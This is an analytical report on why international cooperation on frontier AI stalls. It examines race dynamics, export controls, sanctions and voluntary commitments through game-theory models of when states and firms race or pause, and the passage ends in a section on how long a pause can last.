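# Why International AI Cooperation Stalls: The Race Dynamic, Export Controls, Sanctions and Voluntary Commitments

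## The cooperation problem and the three instruments

A government that could order its AI companies to slow down must decide without knowing whether a rival government would do the same. If the rival also slows down, both countries gain time to test their systems and prepare for misuse. If it does not, the country that slowed down falls behind in a technology with large economic and military uses, and systems built abroad may still create the dangers it feared. This problem makes it hard for states to cooperate on AI by agreeing to limit how fast or how riskily they build the most capable systems (frontier AI). The common explanation for the slow progress of cooperation is a race dynamic, in which each side speeds up or does less safety work because it expects to fall behind otherwise.

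The United States had this argument in public in September 2026. It began when Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, a policy he calls pacing and distinguishes from a halt. Three days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Johnson added that companies that wanted to slow down should do so themselves, but people inside AI companies had already explained why they thought such unilateral restraint would not happen. In July more than 1,200 of them, including senior executives, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers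 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The passage that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes "each company—and country" as under pressure not to slow alone. The signatories asked Washington to help build the tools for a coordinated slowdown, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

### Two games and the security dilemma

Social scientists call this a collective-action problem, in which each party acts sensibly for itself but all end up worse off. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a working paper that applies the idea to AI, uses the psychologist Robyn Dawes's definition, which has two conditions. Each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Whether the first condition holds can depend on the number of parties. Suppose that a developer gains 10 by cutting a corner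 on safety and does 50 of harm, spread evenly over all developers. With two developers, the one who cuts the corner bears 25 of the harm, so it has no reason to do it. With ten, it bears only 5 and comes out ahead, but if all ten cut the corner, each loses 40 overall. Frontier AI has few developers, and the worst harms might fall on each of them in full, so it is not obvious that a developer would gain by cutting corners.

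The prisoner's dilemma is the two-party version of the cooperation problem. In the table below, each side either slows down or races. Outcomes are scored from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's score first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A therefore races, B reasons the same way, and each gets 2 when they could have had 3 if both had slowed. The result is stable because neither side gains by changing its own choice alone, which is the definition of an equilibrium in W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*.

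The stag hunt comes from a story of Rousseau's. If all the hunters keep their posts, they catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. The political scientist Robert Jervis used the story to think about disarmament. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) ranks the outcomes for each hunter from best to worst: sharing the stag, catching a rabbit while the others wait, everyone catching rabbits, and waiting at one's post while someone else chases a rabbit.

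| Stag hunt | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt has two equilibria, one where both players slow and one where both race. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let p be the chance that the rival slows, and treat the scores as amounts instead of ranks. In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing yields 3p + 1(1 − p) and racing yields 4p + 2(1 − p), so racing scores one point more however much the players trust each other. In the stag hunt, slowing yields 4p + 1(1 − p) and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing is better once p passes one half. But if slowing alone would be a disaster, scored at −5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to seven eighths. Jervis made the same point with a hunter who will starve if he misses one meal and so takes the rabbit, even if he likes venison and trusts his companions.

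Repeated play makes cooperation easier in the prisoner's dilemma, because a side that cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. Jervis thought inspection could help by letting each side check the other, and that dividing a large bargain into small steps could limit the loss if one side cheats. Both measures depend on the injured side having time to respond, so they would be less useful if an AI advantage became decisive within months.

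Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Their public statements cannot show whether it is that or a stag hunt, because a developer in either game would sign a call for mutual restraint. In a stag hunt it would mean to keep the commitment, while in a prisoner's dilemma it would still cheat if it could do so unseen. It would sign in the second case because it gains if everyone loses the power to defect.

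Decision-makers can also overlook a possible outcome. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It described what would follow if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and it recommended building, but it left out the possibility that neither would build. Johnson's case against a moratorium has a similar gap, since it compares a restrained America with an unrestrained China and does not assess what would happen if both held back. He did, however, expect Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to "make commitments to one another" when they met later that month.

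Even states that want only to be left alone can get stuck in this way. In the security dilemma Jervis describes, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. The problem is worst when governments do not notice it. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured a Senate committee that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was proof that the Soviet Union was planning aggression.

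Amodei's essay met a similar problem. Besides proposing pacing, it asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The Chinese commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States is pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Misunderstanding explains only part of that reply, because the essay does say that pacing should preserve the American lead. Jervis thought the dilemma eases when others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. That is hard to do with general-purpose AI, because a model that finds hidden flaws in software helps both the people repairing the software and the people attacking it.

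### Is it a race at all?

Babic and Wong (2026) reject the race framing in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. They define a race as a contest over something that only one side can enjoy and that neither can shut the other out of. AI models fit this definition badly because one country's use of a model does not use it up for another, and companies can shut users out, as OpenAI did with users in China, although anyone can run the open models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Babic and Wong argue that US-China competition resembles a stag hunt, a game in which both sides do best by cooperating. The rewards here would be shared commercial gains and the avoidance of dangerous mistakes.

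This argument is persuasive for medicine or education, but weaker for military and intelligence advantage, which consists in being ahead of someone. Whether a game is a stag hunt also depends on how the players rank the outcomes, and Babic and Wong infer that ranking from the nature of the technology rather than measure it. Their reframing would still matter if it is right. Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both games, but trust and good information can be enough for cooperation in a stag hunt, while a prisoner's dilemma also needs enforcement.

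Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, objects to describing AI development as a two-player race. A review of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the United Nations, the African Union and NATO, found them converging on priorities such as accountable algorithms, data protection and help for displaced workers. This is a kind of cooperation that the two-player description hides, though none of those priorities limits how fast anyone builds a more capable model.

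### The actors and the input they compete for

The two governments that matter most have given different reasons for not slowing down. Trump said in September that the United States was "leading China in AI" and should stay ahead, according to a Reuters report relayed by China's state-run Global Times (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). In December, Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao is an adviser and was not announcing policy, but his reason counts against the race explanation because it does not depend on what the Americans do. If a government would rather have everyone develop AI quickly than have everyone hold back, it faces no dilemma, and assurances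 that others will slow down would not persuade it to do the same.

A handful of companies, mostly American, control the leading models. Cooperation among companies is in one respect easier than cooperation among states, since a national legislature can bind all the firms on its territory at once. The second step of Amodei's plan, common limits among companies in democratic countries, needs government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, which no legislature can impose. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed filling this gap with an international organisation able to slow frontier development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Other states have less direct influence and mixed motives. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes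 middle powers as staking their growth on AI, with Britain putting innovation ahead of regulation.

Governments that want to hold a rival back have settled on restricting its access to compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. Ideas and software are easy to copy, but advanced chips are physical goods from a few suppliers and can be stopped at customs. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, called access to chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has an interest in saying so, but a Chinese executive has said much the same. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in July 2024 that money had never been the company's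 problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Liang also estimated that the restrictions forced Chinese firms to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones and attributes China's shortage of compute to limited capital as well as export controls.

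### Export controls, sanctions and voluntary commitments

An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or services go to certain countries or buyers. Governments use it to deny the target an input. It can work even if the target neither agrees to it nor changes its intentions, provided the target cannot buy the goods elsewhere, smuggle them or make its own.

Sanctions are trade or financial penalties meant to weaken a target or change its behaviour. A penalty meant to change behaviour has to be conditional, so the target must know which conduct triggered it and believe that stopping would end it. In practice, sanctions and export controls overlap. The US Commerce Department's Entity List imposes licence requirements on named foreign firms, often because of something those firms did, so it both denies an input and punishes conduct.

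A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court or treaty body can enforce. If it works, it does so by changing p in the earlier calculation, because it gives others a reason to expect restraint. In the first step of Amodei's plan, for example, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its own employees have, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. This promise is easier to keep than a promise to slow down, and Amodei left binding limits on speed to the steps that depend on other people.

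Accounts differ on whether export controls were ever meant to produce cooperation. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American concern in 2021–22 about misuse of advanced AI in general gave way to a policy of slowing China in particular, which took shape in the sweeping controls of October 2022. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* defends controls as protection for a democratic lead. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Amodei connected that lead to safety, arguing that a country two years ahead might use six months of its lead to make its own systems safe, while evenly matched rivals could not spare the time. That argument does not involve an agreement with China. Neither does the dispute that CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes, between hawks who want to keep American technology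 at home and opponents who want to "flood the zone" with it so that the world buys American.

Others hope to combine pressure with cooperation. Amodei's 2026 essay, for example, supports both chip restrictions and eventual global coordination. Chinese commentators criticized this as contradictory, but the two can be compatible, because pressure can make a bargain more attractive to the side under pressure. Jervis, however, argued that unless a state can make continued conflict the worst outcome for its rival, coercion is likely to fail in the short run, and in the long run it tends to convince the rival that the state is aggressive.

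A lack of cooperation therefore counts against export controls only where advocates proposed them as a way to achieve cooperation. Where advocates wanted a lead, the test is whether the lead lasted and whether anyone used the extra time to work on safety.

### Four questions that evidence can answer

The claim that a race dynamic blocks cooperation, and that none of the three instruments removes it, is too broad to test all at once. It depends first on whether racing benefits even those who fear it. The tables above are based on an assumed answer. The actual answer depends on how much a lead is worth, how much of the shared danger falls on the racer, and how people behave when they face such a choice, so formal race models and experiments are relevant evidence.

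Controls and sanctions may lose force as their targets build their own supply. Liang's complaint shows that chip controls were hurting in 2024, but not how long they could continue to hurt. A control that fades after some years may still have caused a useful delay.

For voluntary commitments to produce mutual restraint, companies would have to keep them even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and competitors would have to respond with similar restraint. A company could keep its commitments under those conditions without its rivals ever reciprocating.

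Whether AI cooperation has stalled depends on what counts as cooperation. Chatham House thinks binding coordination on many aspects of AI is close to impossible at present, and finds that most existing efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint. Yet the United States and China agreed in autumn 2026 on an AI dialogue and on a principle of human control over military AI. These agreements are progress in communication, but whether they are also progress towards enforceable limits on frontier development depends on what either government has agreed to give up.

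## Game models of when states race and when they hold back

A government that fears advanced AI may still do better by racing. Whether it does depends on how much a lead is worth, how much risk a shortcut adds, and how badly a disaster would hurt the side that took the shortcut. The tables in the previous section assigned a score to each outcome. Formal models calculate the scores from these quantities, then work out what a self-interested player would choose. They cannot establish the true values, but they show what someone must believe to conclude that racing is unavoidable.

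### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

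If every team knows how capable the others are, the leading team's equilibrium safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the level of enmity between teams. If the lead is larger than e, the leader chooses full safety. At this equilibrium, the runner-up no longer gains by cutting its own precautions to overtake. A team that leads a bitter rival (e = 1) by 0.2 therefore accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With half the enmity and the same lead, the chance would be 60 per cent. The danger is greatest when two teams are almost level, because the winner then takes hardly any precautions.

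More teams make a close finish more likely. The average lead is μ/3 with two teams and μ/6 with five. The table gives the probability of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

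Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities usually makes disaster more likely. A team that has no idea where it stands cannot tell whether cutting a corner would win the race, so it has less reason to cut one. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk, and teams that know they are level take the most. An exception occurs when μ and e are both 0.5, where two teams that know both capabilities face a 67 per cent chance of disaster, against 78 per cent if each knows only its own. Adding teams can also lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak, reckless team is then unlikely to win.

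The model supports part of Amodei's argument that a lead over China would leave time for safety. But the leader in the model uses its lead to work on safety because it knows exactly how likely a disaster is and expects to lose everything if one happens. A real developer that doubted the danger could use the same lead to go faster.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects the outcome. A state that outperforms its rival by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. An advantage of 0.5 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning if m is 1 and a 99 per cent chance if m is 10.

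Learning about a rival then has two opposite effects. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, because the weaker one sees that recklessness will not close the gap, but they cut their precautions sharply if they discover they are close. In a decisive race the second effect is stronger, as Armstrong and colleagues found for bitter rivals. In a race where luck matters more, a small cut in safety barely improves a state's chance of winning, and openness is safer than secrecy. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with strong enmity (0.9 out of 1), the switch between secrecy and openness being safer comes at m = 6.

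They illustrate this with episodes from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the United States built long-range missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented much of the build-up. In the case of Sputnik, the first satellite, information sped up the competition instead. The launch openly demonstrated a close competitor's abilities, and President Eisenhower sped up an American programme that he had been content to leave behind schedule. These cases fit the model, but the paper offers only one for each combination of a small or large gap with open or secret capabilities. That is too few to separate the effect of information from other differences between the cases.

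Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending rose steeply. If AI developers come to believe that a given amount of compute reliably produces a given gain in capability, their race would also become more decisive, and they would have more reason to cut corners.

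Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's system is dangerous too, both sides take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This version seems closer to AI, where companies in second and third place also release powerful models.

A leading state might be able to persuade a laggard to hold back by offering it technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides keep the pact because each does better inside it than outside. When the rewards of being first are high, though, this works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

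### How much trust restraint requires

In these models, each side can adjust its level of safety by degrees. The public argument is usually about a choice between two options, racing and holding back, and whether it is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that it is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those assumptions, states should prefer mutual restraint because a race would raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology.

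*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. Its argument starts from the payoffs that a believer in racing might assign and changes them one at a time. In the table, N is each side's payoff if both hold back, UR is the payoff for racing alone, R is each side's payoff if both race, and UN is the payoff for holding back alone.

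| Step in the argument | N | UR | R | UN | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The believer's view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| Mutual racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty |
| Cooperation brings further gains | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | One third |

The last column is not in the paper, but it follows from the payoffs. Let p again be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back yields pN + (1 − p)UN on average, and racing yields pUR + (1 − p)R. Holding back is at least as good when p(N − UR) is at least (1 − p)(R − UN). Solving for p gives the trust threshold:

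p* = (R − UN) / [(N − UR) + (R − UN)]

With the final payoffs, this is (1 − 0) / [(5 − 3) + (1 − 0)], or one third. A government could therefore reasonably hold back even if it thought its rival was more likely to race than not.

The trust threshold depends heavily on UR, the prize for winning alone. If UR rises from 3 to 4, the threshold rises to one half, and at 4.5 it is two thirds. At 5 the government would have to be certain that its rival would hold back. Above 5 the payoffs have the order of a prisoner's dilemma again. The paper asks readers to consider only the order of the payoffs, not their size. That is enough to distinguish a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, but it barely narrows the range of possible trust thresholds. For example, payoffs of 5, 4.9, 1 and 0 have the same order as the paper's but require 91 per cent trust.

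The table also shows that the most important step in the argument is raising N from 3 to 5, which produces the stag hunt. Making mutual racing more dangerous does not change the game, because a side that is tempted to race alone does not expect the mutual race. Lowering the value of winning removes the temptation but gives neither side a reason to trust the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower it because a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage its data centres, and because a small lead in AI might not bring military dominance. They justify raising N by the benefits of cooperation, including shared safety research, verification and enforcement, and by the extra time that deterrence might provide. Some of these exist only once governments have reached an agreement, so the final payoffs depend on part of the problem already being solved.

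They also answer the objection that a rival may race anyway. They do not say what a government should do if it were certain of that, because they think certainty is unrealistic and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. In the formula, a government's own conduct changes p, so expecting a rival to race or to hold back helps make that outcome more likely.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) accept that either game is possible and ask what determines which one applies. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has only a chance x. If either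 accelerates, both lose c, which represents disasters that harm both.

Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs c. If the gain is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, it is a coordination game like the stag hunt. In the coordination case, putting these payoffs into the trust formula gives a simple result:

p* = (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

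Before it holds back, a country needs to think its rival is likely enough to do the same, and the likelihood it needs is the competitive gain from racing divided by the shared danger. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, the gain is 2. If the danger is 8, the country needs to think its rival is at least 25 per cent likely to hold back. If the danger is 3, it needs 67 per cent. If A then rises to 18, the gain becomes 4, which is more than the danger of 3, so no amount of trust is enough and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

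A country in this model never holds back against a rival that it knows will accelerate, however large c is. One accelerating country creates all the danger, so a second adds none and might as well try to win. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one, an important point on which the models disagree. A country's reason to hold back alone depends on how much danger that would remove, which can be little even when the total danger is enormous.

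### Four outcomes for two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow restraint by one side to remove some of the danger. Dung is one of the seven authors, and two others work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. In their model each of two states either races or pauses. The result depends on four quantities:

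- The capability gap, Δ, is the lead of the state in front.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be, measured against a safe win worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far luck can overcome a lead. Mathematically it is 1/m in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

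A state that pauses has a safety level s of 1, and a state that races has 0.85, which means a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Racing also makes it more likely to win. Let q be a state's chance of losing if both pause, and let b = (1 − s)/σ be the speed gained by racing. If its rival pauses, the state does best to pause as well when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−b)] × q − 1

and if its rival races, it does best to pause when

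C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(b) − 1] × q − 1

Comparing C with these thresholds for each state gives the four outcomes. The only stable result is for both states to pause in Safe Harmony and for both to race in Preemption. Trust is the stag hunt, where either result is stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses out of fear of catastrophe, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The table gives the values of C for which each outcome occurs when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty (σ = 0.1).

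| Positions | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Below 1.6 | Does not occur | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| One state leads by 0.2 | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Does not occur | Above 3.6 |

With W at 1, a threshold of 1.6 means that a catastrophe is 1.6 times as far below defeat as defeat is below victory. Human extinction would easily meet that threshold. Between level rivals, assurances can help across a wide range of catastrophe severities, because each would pause if it expected the other to. Once one side has a clear lead, assurances matter less and the outcome depends on how much the laggard fears catastrophe. Pausing is easier when luck plays a larger role. If σ doubles to 0.2, the two thresholds for level rivals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

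Allowing the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning only changes the units of Armstrong and colleagues' model, although Roussel and colleagues present it as a departure. If their payoffs are rescaled so that a catastrophe counts as 0 and a safe win as 1, the older model's enmity equals W/(1 + C), so a greater fear of catastrophe has the same effect as weaker enmity. The important change is that states have only two options, a full pause or an open race. When each state can cut its precautions slightly, small cuts can lead to further cuts. Having only two options prevents this, so mutual restraint can be stable. For the same reason, an agreement with one clear line may be easier to keep than one that permits degrees of caution.

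Roussel and colleagues derive the 15 per cent figure from surveys of AI researchers, in which the median estimate for human extinction is around 5 per cent and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents give at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes that bad. Those surveys asked about advanced AI in general, whereas the figure in the model represents the additional risk from racing instead of pausing, with the risk after a pause set at zero. The states also continue to compete during a "pause", since one of them still wins, so the word describes slow and perfectly safe development more than a halt.

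The same 15 per cent also determines how much speed a racing state gains, because b depends on s. If the assumed risk doubles to 30 per cent, the cost at which a state would pause against a racing rival of equal capability rises from 8.9 to about 21, even though racing is more dangerous, because the rival is also faster. If the risk doubles but the speed gain stays the same, the threshold falls to about 3.

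Lower estimates of risk matter even more. With the original speed gain, a government that puts the risk from racing at 1 per cent would pause alongside a pausing rival of equal capability only if it thought a catastrophe at least 38 times as bad as a safe win is good, up from 1.6 times. Two governments that agree on how bad a catastrophe would be could therefore choose differently because they disagree about how likely it is.

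### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In most of the models so far, each side chooses once and cannot respond to what the other does. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let each side respond continuously. They examine when two profit-seeking firms would follow Amodei's pacing proposal without government intervention.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutional readiness, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, can rise as the leading firm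 moves further above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose that the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g and their profits grow at g(α − β) without any danger. Per unit of initial profit, this is worth

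1 / [r − g(α − β)]

If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in one number, the effective hazard λ. It is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. Racing is then worth

1 / [r − (α − β) + λ]

Pacing is at least as valuable as racing when its denominator is no larger, which means when

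λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth that the firms give up by pacing together, and the left-hand side is the danger they avoid.

In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9. Pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 and racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345, so both firms earn about 16 per cent more by pacing. These values illustrate the method and are not estimates for the AI industry.

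That pacing pays more does not mean that it will happen. Against a rival that races whatever happens, a firm that slows down loses growth at the rate (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress continues to eat into its profits. This gives a second, higher cutoff, and the two divide the possibilities into three ranges:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example, racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
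- If λ lies between 0.5 and (1 − g)α, which is 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

With λ at 0.9, the firms are in the middle range, which resembles a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm with a small lead that slows down alone. If its rival catches up and then slows down too, both are safe from then on. If the rival catches up and keeps racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing all along, so racing is slightly better against such a rival.

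When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, both firms do better if both race. This corresponds to the view of Gao Wen, the Chinese adviser who called development paramount. Evidence of a higher hazard could make pacing attractive to people who hold that view.

Faster safety research helps, because a higher g reduces the growth that pacing sacrifices. If g were 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would make racing unstable. But if the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, an equilibrium with racing can survive even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can. The firms may also prefer to keep racing if capability is already far above the threshold, because they would lose growth and remain in danger during the long wait for safety to catch up. If today's systems are already well beyond what safety research can handle,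 pacing is harder to sustain than the example suggests.

Pacing also depends on each firm seeing what the other does, and firms often use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it, during which a rival cannot see the capability. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. In the middle range, where the hazard is always below the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the other values above, their formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time for a constant hazard of 0.9, but only about 0.09 for a hazard of 0.6. At or above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing with any lag. When the hazard is in the middle range, outside evaluators with access to internal models, like those Amodei has offered to admit, could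 therefore make it possible for firms to pace rather than race.

This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, but information has different effects in each model. When each side moves only once, learning that a rival is close encourages recklessness, and nobody can react to it afterwards. When the sides can respond to each other, information exposes cheating and makes the threat of renewed racing credible. A government deciding how open to be would need to know which situation it is in, because openness without any arrangement for mutual restraint could make a close race worse.

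The players in this model are firms, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The results don't automatically carry over to governments. Firms in the model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, while governments are also accountable for the deaths it would cause, which should make pacing easier. Governments may also care more about relative power. That would bring β close to α, so joint progress would gain them almost nothing. The lower cutoff would then fall towards zero while the upper one stayed where it was. Two such governments would lose almost nothing by slowing down together but a great deal by slowing down alone, so almost the whole problem would be trusting each other to slow down.

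### Payoffs, governments and perceptions

The payoffs in each of these models are assumptions. Nobody has measured the value of reaching AGI first, and a different value can change the conclusion. Abraham and colleagues point out, for example, that followers might benefit so much from a leader's work that coming second is better than coming first. In their formula, A − B would then be negative and nobody would gain by accelerating. They also cite evidence that the United States concentrates on building the most advanced AI models, while China may care more about deploying them widely. If so, the two countries have different goals, and a game model with identical players could be wrong about both.

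A state also contains groups with conflicting interests. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, but in September the Speaker of the US House left it to the companies to decide whether to slow down. Roussel and colleagues note that a governing party facing an election every four years may choose policies that harm the country in the long run. A payoff that combines the interests of voters, companies and armed forces hides these conflicts, and a government that would gain from a pause might still be unable to impose one at home.

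Perceptions matter more than the true risk, because governments act on what they believe. The RAND model assumes that both countries judge the danger alike. Suppose instead that one government puts the shared danger at 8 and the other puts it at 1, while the competitive gain from racing is still 2. The second government races whatever its rival does. The first would hold back if it thought its rival at least 25 per cent likely to do so, but if it knows what the other believes, it expects the other to race and so races too. This would happen even if the true danger were 8 for both. It would also happen if both governments put the danger at 8 but each wrongly thought that the other put it at 1.

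## Models of how long a pause or an agreement can last

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, pacing can depend on each firm seeing soon enough that the other has sped up. Governments would face the same timing problem. A country that keeps an agreement has a limited time, its response window, to discover a violation and react before the violator's gain becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long that window might be between two AI powers and why it would shrink while both hold back.

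### How a follower catches a leader that has stopped

The follower in the model progresses by doing its own research and by learning from the leader. This learning, called diffusion, closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it is fast when the leader is far ahead and slows as the follower gets closer.

In a simplified case, both countries advance by one unit of capability a month, and the follower is six units (six months) behind. Its own research supplies 0.2 units a month and diffusion supplies the other 0.8. If the leader stops, the follower keeps its old speed only at first. Once it has closed half the gap, diffusion supplies 0.4 units a month, and just before it draws level it has only its own 0.2. The first half of the gap takes about four months and the second half about eight, so a six-month lead allows a 12-month pause. In general, if a is the speed of the follower's own research,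 G is the gap and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month (0.133 in this case), the catch-up time is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

The full model adds growing compute and AI systems that speed up AI research. In its calibration, a follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI development, and then solved for the rate of diffusion that fits them, so neither the 81 per cent nor the 12 months is a measurement. In the simplified version, the same 12-month catch-up time would imply a diffusion share of 94 per cent for a follower four months behind and 58 per cent for one eight months behind.

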